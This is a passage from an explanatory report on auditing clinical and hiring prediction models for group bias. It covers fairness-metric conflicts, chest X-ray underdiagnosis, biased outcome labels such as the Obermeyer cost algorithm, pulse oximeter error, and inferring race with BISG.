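Good calibration doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gave every patient their group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whom to treat. Treatment can also distort the comparison, as Neher and Wolfson (2026) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*. If doctors successfully treat the patients whom a model identifies as high-risk, fewer of them have the predicted event, and the model appears to overestimate their risk. If one group gets more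 of that treatment, the model will look miscalibrated for that group. Neher and Wolfson therefore compare predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without the treatment.

### Why the metrics conflict

In the screening example, the model detects the same share of sick people in both groups, and its alerts are equally reliable. However, 20% of healthy people in group A get a false alarm, compared with about 9% in group B. Equalizing these false alarm rates would make the groups differ in either the share of sick people detected or the reliability of alerts.

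Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short identity. Let $p$ be the prevalence, the share of a group that has the disease, and $N$ the number of patients. The number of true positives is sensitivity × $pN$. From the definition of PPV, the number of false positives is the number of true positives times $(1 - \text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ healthy people gives the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity:

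$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.089 for group B. If groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. Raising group B's rate to 20% at the same sensitivity would mean 180 false alarms instead of 80, and would lower the group's PPV to 31%.

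Chouldechova examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had shown that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Both claims were right because the two groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data.

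Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, with no threshold. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, sick people have the same average score in every group, and so do healthy people. The conflict takes one line of algebra. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its prevalence, so if sick people average $x$ and healthy people average $y$,

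$$p = px + (1-p)y, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x)$$

Two groups with different prevalences can have the same $x$ and $y$ only if $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, which means the model is always certain and always right. The theorem therefore has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal prevalence. Chouldechova's identity allows a third, because a model that never raises a false alarm has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever its sensitivity.

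Few clinical models come close to any of these exceptions, but the conflict is often small. If the prevalences were 10% and 11%, with the same PPV and sensitivity as before, the false positive rates would be 8.9% and 9.9%. A vendor could not attribute a ten-point gap in false positive rates to that difference in prevalence.

### Letting the clinical use decide

A common reply is that an audit doesn't need every metric to be equal, because the harm from a wrong score is what matters, and that harm depends on how clinicians use the score. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) work through three uses in *KAISEN*.

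Discharge planners use readmission scores to arrange home nursing and early follow-up. Roy and colleagues would compare missed-case rates for these scores, because a miss sends a high-risk patient home without help, while a false alarm only wastes a visit. They would do the same for sepsis alerts, citing a study that associated each hour's delay in effective treatment for septic shock with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. But staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore real ones, so the comparison has to hold the alarm rate fixed. For a score that predicts death in hospital, they would put calibration first, because doctors use the percentage itself when they talk to families about how far to continue treatment. If the score inflates the risk for one group, doctors could give up on treating those patients too early.

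This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves some hard cases. Hospitals also use mortality scores to decide who moves to intensive care, where underestimating the risk is the worse mistake. Choosing the metric according to how the score is used also gives the auditor discretion, and an auditor who picks the metric after seeing the results can nearly always find one that makes the system look good. It seems safer to name the main metric beforehand and publish the others as well.

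Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, show how much an audit's conclusion can depend on the fairness measure used. They reweighted the training data of a model for patients with diabetes, then compared it with a conventional version on 20,203 hospital encounters. The gap between groups in the share of patients flagged fell from 0.206 to 0.124, but the equalised odds ratio, which is 1 when error rates are the same in every group, worsened from 0.444 to 0.291. They had named the gap in flagging as their main fairness measure, and reporting it alone would have made the change look like a success.

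Chest X-ray models show a similar trade-off. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tests ways of making a model's output depend less on the patient's sex. One such adjustment to a model that detects fluid in the lungs narrowed the gap in error rates between the sexes from 0.102 to 0.088, but raised the highest expected calibration error from 0.020 to 0.037.

### The chest X-ray study of 2021

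Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, focused mainly on missed illness because of its consequences in triage. If software wrongly declares an X-ray clear, the patient goes to the back of the queue, whereas a patient given the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor.

The researchers trained the same type of neural network on each of three public X-ray collections, from hospitals in Boston and Stanford and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and then on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). The networks learned to predict a list of diseases and a "no finding" label. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of images with a disease label that the network marked "no finding". The researchers used a single threshold for all groups and averaged each network's results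 over five training runs with different random starting points.

In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. The network missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford and combined data.

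The results for race and insurance come from Boston alone, because the other two collections did not record either. The NIH data showed a different pattern, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. That may be partly chance, since the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

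The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues infer that the networks labeled these patients healthy too often, rather than simply being less accurate for them. Prevalence may explain part of this, at least for age, since far fewer of the under-20s were sick. If a network gives lower scores to a group with less disease and the same threshold applies to everyone, it will miss more of that group's cases and raise fewer false alarms, even if it reads every image equally well.

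Another of the study's metrics supports this. Among patients the network declared healthy, the share who were actually ill was lower for women than for men and lower for young patients than for old ones. Women and young patients therefore fared worse on one metric and better on another, as one would expect from Chouldechova's identity. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in prevalence but argue that underdiagnosis rates should still be equal, because a missed patient loses treatment whatever the reason. Their argument is a good one when the network is used for triage, but it does not establish whether the remedy is a better network or a different threshold.

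The disease labels are another weakness. Software extracted them from clinical records, so the networks may have learned from diagnoses that were already biased.

### What newer studies find

Large gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) uses the Boston X-rays to test a model trained on images and text. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%, and gaps were generally wider for combinations of characteristics than for single ones.

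*BenchX* (2026), a comparison of cancer-detection models, reports much lower F1 scores for patients under 40, almost no difference by sex, and lower scores for Black and white patients than for Asian patients. The F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV, so it falls when a disease is rare. The hypothetical model with 80% sensitivity and specificity in both groups would have an F1 score of 0.62 in group A and 0.44 in group B. Tumour rates differ considerably between the groups in *BenchX*, so some of the age gap is probably due to cancer being rarer in young people.

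Other models show hardly any disparity. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports results for 62,285 cases. The model missed 38.6% of readmissions among white patients and 38.7% among Black patients, and the widest gap between any two racial or ethnic categories was about three percentage points. PPV was also nearly the same across race and age groups. The model still does not perform very well for any group. Its overall AUC is 0.689, and it misses more than a third of readmissions in each of these groups.

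A finding of no disparity can also come from having too few patients. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) concerns a model that predicts which people with mild memory problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. The model missed 18.6% of the men who developed it (95% confidence interval 12.5% to 25.2%) and 15.8% of the women (8.9% to 22.8%). The intervals overlap, and the paper concludes that there is no statistically significant disparity. But with intervals this wide, the miss rate for men could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower than the rate for women to 12 points higher. Some of the racial groups had fewer than 30 people, and the paper rightly calls those results preliminary.

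Wide gaps appear more often between age groups than between men and women, both in these studies and in the Epic sepsis model. An audit that covered only race and sex, as New York's hiring audits do, would miss the age gaps.

### An audit procedure step by step

KAISEN is a software pipeline for auditing models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Roy and colleagues tested it on artificial patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases. Because they had built the disparities into the data themselves, they could check whether the audit found them. The results are therefore evidence about the audit method and not about real patients. It has five steps:

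1. Divide the patients into groups. KAISEN uses race, sex, age and 12 social characteristics, such as insurance, income and housing, along with three combinations chosen in advance. It marks groups that are too small to test.
2. Calculate the AUC, sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration error for each group, and test the differences in error rates.
3. Look for the cause, by checking whether the model relies on misleading stand-ins for group membership or whether the recorded outcomes are unreliable.
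4. Try out corrections on one part of the data and check them on another.
5. Keep measuring the gap after the model goes into use, with an alarm if it widens.

The main measure in the second step is the equalised odds difference, the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate between groups $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{EOD} = \max\left(|\text{sensitivity}_a - \text{sensitivity}_b|,\ |\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b|\right)$$

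The software uses a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the EOD. It draws patients at random from the data, allowing repeats, until it has a new sample of the same size, then recalculates the EOD. It does this 5,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

A separate permutation test checks whether chance could explain the gap. The software shuffles the group labels 5,000 times, swapping them only between patients with the same outcome so that each group keeps its prevalence. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the gaps in the shuffled data, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to the pymetrics data, then adjusts for the number of tests.

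The size of a gap did not reliably predict whether it was statistically significant. The EOD for race averaged 0.274 and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. For food security, it averaged only 0.185 but was significant for all 16, because the groups were larger. For age, it averaged 0.113 and was never significant, but the smallest age group had so few sick patients that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more. The largest gap, 0.703, was for combinations of race and insurance, some of which had only about 30 patients. Roy and colleagues had not planned to test the combinations and did not claim these gaps as findings.

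Averages also hid serious calibration errors. The expected calibration error was about 0.07 on average, but the error in the worst score band was about 0.34. A patient whose mortality score falls in that band could get a badly wrong prognosis, even from a model with a low average error.

The search for causes was the least dependable step. When Roy and colleagues told the software which data columns were the stand-ins, it identified the cause in all 144 test cases. When they gave it the wrong columns, it recognised none of the 48 disparities that came from the model, and in 36 of those cases it reported no material disparity. The output did not warn the user of these errors. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing the list of columns and the smallest detectable gap with every result, which would let readers tell whether the model was fair or the test was too weak to detect a disparity.

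### Comparing similar patients

Similar patients can also get different predictions even when group averages match. *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI* (Xu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents EquiLense, a tool built to look for this. It pairs real patients with nearly identical clinical details, such as age, other illnesses and type of surgery, then averages the absolute difference between each pair's predicted risks.

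Researchers audited a model that predicts delirium after surgery, using the records of 59,047 patients. The predictions for two similar white patients differed by 7.4 percentage points on average. For a white patient and a similar Asian patient, the difference was 11.9 points. When the researchers removed race from the model's inputs, most of these differences shrank, and the model was almost as accurate as before.

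The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so it doesn't show whether Asian patients got higher or lower predictions, which an auditor would need to know to judge the harm. The result also depends on which details count as similar, and predictions can be consistent but still wrong. The delirium model, which Xu and colleagues built only as a demonstration, was 84% accurate but caught only 26% of cases. About 15% of patients had delirium, so a model that flagged nobody would have been about 85% accurate.

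### Searching for groups that nobody named

KAISEN and EquiLense rely on the auditor to choose the groups. With a dozen characteristics there are thousands of possible combinations, and the worst errors may affect a group that nobody thought to check. Neher and Wolfson propose an "unfairness tree" that searches for such groups.

The software sorts the patients by one characteristic, such as age. For each age, it calculates the share of all deaths and the share of all predicted deaths among patients up to that age. If the model is equally well calibrated at every age, the two shares rise together. If patients under 60 account for 30% of the deaths but only 20% of the predicted deaths, the gap is 0.10. The software records the largest gap, then repeats the process for every other characteristic.

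The method shuffles the outcomes and predictions among the patients 500 times to find out which gaps could be due to chance. It picks the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a gap, if that evidence is still significant after correcting for the number of characteristics tested. It then splits the patients in two at the value where the difference is greatest, and repeats the process within each group. It stops when it finds nothing significant or reaches five levels of splits. The final groups combine characteristics, as in older women with low blood pressure.

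In simulations with 1,000 patients and no disparity, the software made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It made at least one split in 94% of simulations with a large calibration error. At that sample size, it usually missed small errors, identifying the characteristics responsible only about 6% of the time.

Neher and Wolfson then applied the method to 30,510 heart attack patients from a trial in the early 1990s. They fitted six models to predict death within 30 days, all with AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.82 and generally good calibration overall. For one model, the search found 5,013 patients outside the United States, with no earlier cardiovascular disease and a long wait for relief, who died more often than predicted. The model overestimated the risk for another group of 5,993 US patients with less severe signs. An audit by race or sex alone would not have singled out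 either group.

The groups an audit identifies still depend on the metric. Neher and Wolfson found different groups when they searched for gaps in sensitivity or PPV instead of calibration, although age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure came up repeatedly.

A search of this kind also tends to exaggerate the gaps it finds, because it selects the groups with the largest ones, and some of those are large partly by chance. Neher and Wolfson set aside a fifth of the patients to check for this. Many of the gaps reappeared in those patients, more reliably when groups of fewer than 50 people were ignored. They still describe the estimates as exploratory, because nobody has yet worked out valid confidence intervals for groups found this way. An auditor who finds such a group can specify it before the next audit and test it on new patients.

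## When the outcome or the measurement is itself biased

Sensitivity, calibration and the other clinical metrics compare a model's predictions with an outcome label, which is a recorded outcome such as a diagnosis or a hospital bill. Developers usually train the model to predict the same label that auditors later check it against. If the label is wrong more often for one group, the model learns the error and the audit does not detect it.

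Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of them in group A but only 60 in group B, whose members see doctors less often. In both groups, a model flags 80% of the diagnosed people but only 20% of the undiagnosed people, because their records contain fewer clues.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 90 | 60 |
| Diagnosed and flagged | 72 | 48 |
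| Undiagnosed and flagged | 2 | 8 |
| Sensitivity according to the audit | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 74% | 56% |

The auditor finds no difference between the groups and passes the model. The audit also counts eight of the model's correct flags in group B as false alarms, because these people were never diagnosed.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Hospitals often cannot measure how much care a patient needs, so developers use a proxy, such as the cost of care or the number of visits (Cary, Zink and colleagues, 2023, *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms*). The best-known audit of such a proxy is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined a commercial algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care management programs, which offer extra nursing and primary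 care appointments to people with complex health problems.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Race was not an input. At the academic hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the program automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

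The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. The percentages in the first row below are approximate, calculated from the Black share of all patient records (11.9%) and of those selected automatically (17.7%).

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Selected automatically | about 4.5% | about 2.8% |
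| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who compared selection rates, as in hiring, would have concluded that the algorithm favored Black patients, because the impact ratio for white patients is about 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor who checked calibration on cost would have found almost no bias, since Black and white patients with the same score had similar later costs. The disparity appears only in the last row, where Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, so they had to be sicker to qualify.

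The cause was a difference in spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 on each condition a white patient has and $1,600 on each condition a Black patient has. A predicted cost of $8,000 then corresponds to four conditions in a white patient and five in a Black patient. More generally, if spending per condition in group $g$ is $k_g$, then at any given predicted cost

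$$\frac{\text{conditions}_{\text{Black}}}{\text{conditions}_{\text{white}}} = \frac{k_{\text{white}}}{k_{\text{Black}}}$$

Making the cost predictions more accurate would not close this gap. Even a perfect prediction of cost would understate Black patients' needs.

Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the lower spending on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Poorer patients may find it harder to get to appointments because of transport, work or childcare. Race may also affect care directly, through doctors' prejudices or patients' distrust. In an earlier trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. Black patients in the study had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis, which is consistent with both explanations. The study does not establish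 how much each cause contributes.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated swapping a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% is a measure of the gap more than a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve, because the swaps used health information that a real algorithm would have to predict. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because it comes from diagnoses and may be too low for people who rarely see a doctor. If so, the true gap is larger.

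Laboratory results and vital signs supported the finding. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had more severe kidney failure and anemia. These measurements depend less on a doctor's judgment than a diagnosis does, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

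### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They tested each model on the third of patients they had kept out of training. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

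| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, but made much less difference to how well the models found expensive or sick patients. However, the patients chosen for their chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of spending, compared with 16.5% for those chosen for their predicted cost, which matters to a hospital that mainly wants to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable for that purpose. But they point out that these programs mostly work by preventing emergencies and don't reduce spending overall, which is an argument for predicting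 avoidable costs or health.

Doctors' review of the scores did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Picking the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patient records and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were planning to include an improved label in a future version. The 84% reduction was therefore measured during development and doesn't show what happened to patients afterwards.

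Several years later, there was still little published evidence of fixes being used. Cary and colleagues, including Obermeyer, reviewed 45 articles from 2011 to 2022 on healthcare applications and tools. Only one presented a way of reducing bias that had been used in clinical practice.

### Pulse oximeters and biased inputs

Bias can also enter through the measurements a model uses to make predictions. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a fingertip, uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. A laboratory can measure this directly, but only from a sample of arterial blood.

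In 2020, researchers compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes of them in 1,609 patients at the University of Michigan Hospital and 8,392 intensive care patients at 178 hospitals. They counted how often the blood sample showed an oxygen level below 88% when the oximeter read 92% to 96%. When an oximeter misses low oxygen in this way, doctors call it occult hypoxemia.

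| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for patients' age, sex and circulation made almost no difference. The study's weaknesses include comparing patients by race instead of measuring their skin tone, and covering only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood sample. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* also criticizes the study for combining devices from different manufacturers, so the result may not apply to every device.

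Other research generally supports the finding, although the average error is often small. In the systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, 30 of 44 studies found that oximeters were more likely to overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Some of the devices in the older studies are now obsolete.

A small average error can cause many missed cases. Suppose clinicians act on blood oxygen readings below 92%, and a patient's true level is 90%. If a pulse oximeter's readings follow a bell curve around the true level with a standard deviation of two points, it will miss the low oxygen 16% of the time. If it also reads one point too high on average, it will miss it 31% of the time. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* found this pattern in five devices that England's National Health Service supplied for home use. Average error differed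 fairly little by skin tone, but the devices missed low oxygen much more often in patients with darker skin. They also gave these patients fewer false alarms.

Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' pulse oximeter readings would not remove the racial bias. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) reports that oximeters overestimate oxygen levels by an average of 2.60 percentage points for Black patients, 2.47 for Asian patients and 1.58 for white patients, but the racial gap widens at lower readings. True oxygen levels at a given reading also vary more among Black patients, and subtracting a constant would not reduce that variation.

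There is less evidence about how much harm these errors do. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, another systematic review, found that patients with undetected low oxygen fare worse, but that the evidence on racial differences in the harm was insufficient for a firm conclusion. Zhang, Jung and Mahajan (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, tried to separate the effect of oximeter errors from other ways race could affect treatment. They found that the errors had little effect on how often intensive care patients went on a ventilator. That is evidence against one kind of harm, but clinicians also use oximeters for other decisions, such as how much oxygen to give.

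#### From the oximeter to the model

Oximeter readings that overstate a patient's oxygen level can mislead doctors, and they can also cause errors in models that use them. Researchers tested the effect on models using 163,396 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements. They trained models that differed only in which measurement they used. Among patients whose oxygen the oximeter overstated by at least three points, the models using blood measurements predicted 63% of hospital deaths, and those using oximeter readings predicted 59%.

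An auditor can detect this kind of error by comparing predictions with deaths, because a death record doesn't depend on the oximeter. The error is much harder to find when the oximeter also supplies the label. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that estimates oxygen from a person's breathing, with oximeter readings as the correct answers. The oximeter readings were higher for Black people than for white people, but the model's estimates differed less between the two groups. The paper interprets this as a reduction in bias, which is plausible but would need blood samples to confirm. An auditor who trusted the oximeter would count the model's lower estimates for Black people as errors.

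The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect the accuracy of pulse oximeters. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends that manufacturers test each new device on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The average error should differ between groups by less than 1.5 percentage points when true oxygen saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

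The draft is not binding, and even the final version will contain only recommendations. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalizing the draft was a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027. The limits also apply to average error, not to missed cases. In the example above, a one-point error would be within the limit but nearly double the missed cases, so testing for both would be safer.

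### Labels in hiring

Hiring models often have the same problem as the cost algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these models predict employers' decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which can reflect racial and gender bias. A model trained on current employees, as pymetrics' models are, also reflects past decisions about whom to hire and keep.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women would do a job equally well, but managers would rate 60 of the men and 45 of the women as strong performers. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly will recommend 60 men and 45 women. The impact ratio is 0.75, so the model fails the four-fifths rule. But if the employer adjusts for qualifications by counting only applicants with high predicted ratings as qualified, the model recommends every qualified man and woman. The ratio among qualified applicants is then 1, which hides the managers' bias.

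Comparing selection rates gave the better result here because the men and women were equally able, but it gave the wrong result for the cost algorithm because Black patients were sicker on average and needed more help. An auditor therefore needs some evidence about the groups' needs or abilities before interpreting a difference in selection rates.

### Checks for a biased label

The simplest check is to repeat the audit with several outcomes. For a care management tool, these could be total costs, emergency admissions and chronic conditions. If the groups look equal on one outcome but not on another, the auditor should find out why the results differ. In hiring, an auditor could compare managers' ratings with sales, error rates or how long employees stay. These measures have their own biases. For example, a manager may give the best sales territories to favored employees.

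It also helps to include an outcome that depends less on access to care or on someone's opinion. Blood samples served this purpose for oximeters, as did blood pressure and blood sugar for the cost algorithm. Death is another option. Tipton and colleagues describe three studies of scores proposed for rationing intensive care in a crisis. At the same predicted risk, Black patients died less often than white patients, so rationing by these scores could have wrongly given Black patients lower priority. Death is still an imperfect measure of how ill someone was, because it also depends on treatment.

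An auditor should also look for people with no recorded outcome. Suppose doctors test 700 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women for a disease. They find 60 cases in each group, and a model had flagged 48 of them, which gives a sensitivity of 80% for both sexes. The model flagged nobody among the untested. The true sensitivity depends on how many untested people are ill:

| Share of untested people who are ill | Sensitivity for men | Sensitivity for women |
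|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 1% | 76% | 72% |
| 5% | 64% | 51% |

About 9% of the men's tests were positive, compared with 20% of the women's, which suggests that doctors test women only when the signs are stronger. If so, more ill women than ill men may be going untested. But the disease could instead be more common in women. A stronger check is to test a random sample of the people whom doctors would normally leave out, if the test is safe enough. Bana proposes the equivalent for hiring, which is to let some applicants past the screen at random.

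Sometimes no better measure exists. Tipton and colleagues describe two studies of the Emergency Severity Index, which US emergency departments use to decide who needs care first. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities were more likely than white patients to get a less urgent score. Staff may have underestimated how ill these patients were, or the patients may have arrived with less serious problems, a possibility the researchers raised. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, and later records may not either, because the score affects how quickly a patient is treated and therefore what happens next.

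The same is true when an employer's only record of performance is managers' ratings. If one group's ratings are lower, an auditor cannot tell from them whether the managers are biased or the group's work is worse. The auditor can still calculate how biased the ratings would have to be to change the result, as in the table for untested patients, and publish that figure with the audit.

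## The data an audit needs

Many of the checks described so far depend on records that employers, hospitals and vendors don't always keep. An auditor needs at least seven pieces of information about each person the tool assessed, including the people it rejected or didn't flag.

| Record | What the auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The tool's output, as a score if there is one | Calculate rates at other thresholds |
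| The threshold in use at the time | Work out whom the tool recommended or flagged |
| Group membership, and who recorded it | Compare groups |
| The outcome, and whether anyone checked for it | Count errors, or tell a healthy patient from an untested one |
| The job or hospital | Find disparities that disappear in pooled results |
| The date and the version of the tool | See whether a gap is growing, or belongs to an old version |
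| What the human decided | Check whether staff followed the tool equally often for each group |

An audit needs the date and site of each record, which are easy to overlook. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An planned to correct for changes over time in their hospital data but couldn't, because they had no year or site for each visit. Records of the human decision are often harder to get. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that a model's records can show who ranked highly but not who got a job offer or accepted it.

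### Real, pooled and constructed data

The best evidence of harm comes from the employer or hospital that uses the tool, because its records cover real people at the threshold it uses. But these records exist only once the tool is making recommendations, and one employer may have too few applicants from a group to detect harm.

A vendor can pool records from many clients, which makes the groups larger. But pooling can also hide disparities that run in opposite directions in different jobs, and the combined figures may differ greatly from any one employer's. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit firm Eticas, noticed that the population breakdowns in some published New York audits suggested the data came from somewhere else.

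Constructed data, such as invented patients or résumés that differ only in the name, are available before a tool goes live. The auditor controls every detail and can therefore attribute a change in the output to the detail that changed. But the auditor also chooses the mix of cases, so the results can't show how many real people a disparity affects.

With real or pooled data, the auditor usually has to trust the audited company to supply complete records. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators pick a small random sample of audited systems and run them again alongside the developers and auditors. That seems worthwhile, since a vendor could otherwise leave out its worst jobs without anyone noticing.

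### Finding out who belongs to which group

The usual advice is to ask people to report their own characteristics. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) recommends this wherever possible. The paper sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

Many people don't answer demographic questions, including about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data. Researchers often drop incomplete records. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, for example, excluded X-rays that lacked the patient's age or sex, and only two of its five public datasets recorded race. Dropping records is harmless if the people excluded resemble the rest, but an auditor can rarely check whether they do.

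Administrative records are another source. A hospital may already have each patient's race on record, but a receptionist may have guessed it, or someone may have merged several categories into "other". Alderman and colleagues therefore ask dataset owners to report who recorded each characteristic, whether anyone changed it, and how many entries say "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say".

### Inferring race from a name and address

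When nobody has recorded race, US analysts often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Researchers developed the method to study racial disparities in healthcare, and US regulators later used it to look for discrimination in car loans. It combines census data on surnames with census data on where people live. Let $a_r$ be the share of people with a particular surname who belong to racial group $r$, and $b_r$ the share of everyone in group $r$ who lives in a particular area. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone with that surname in that area belongs to group $r$ is

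$$\frac{a_r\, b_r}{\sum_k a_k\, b_k}$$

The sum in the denominator covers all the racial groups.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. A neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 3 in 10,000 of its Black people. For a resident with that surname,

$$P(\text{Black}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.0003}{0.4 \times 0.0003 + 0.6 \times 0.0001} = 0.67$$

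If the same person moved to a neighbourhood with the two proportions reversed, the probability would fall to 0.18, and an auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group would count this person as white. *STRATA* (2025) cites evidence that this error is common for members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods.

The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within a racial group, which is often untrue because relatives with the same surname tend to live near each other. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) addresses this by adding voter records of where each surname occurs. The census data have gaps too. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

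#### How the errors change a measured disparity

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared inferred race with self-reported race for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. They used a version of BISG that also uses first names, and gave each voter the most likely label. The label was right for 81% of all voters, but for only 65% of the 433,825 Black voters. The software labelled another 32% of Black voters as white. Xin and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, but that is the share of "Black" labels that were correct.

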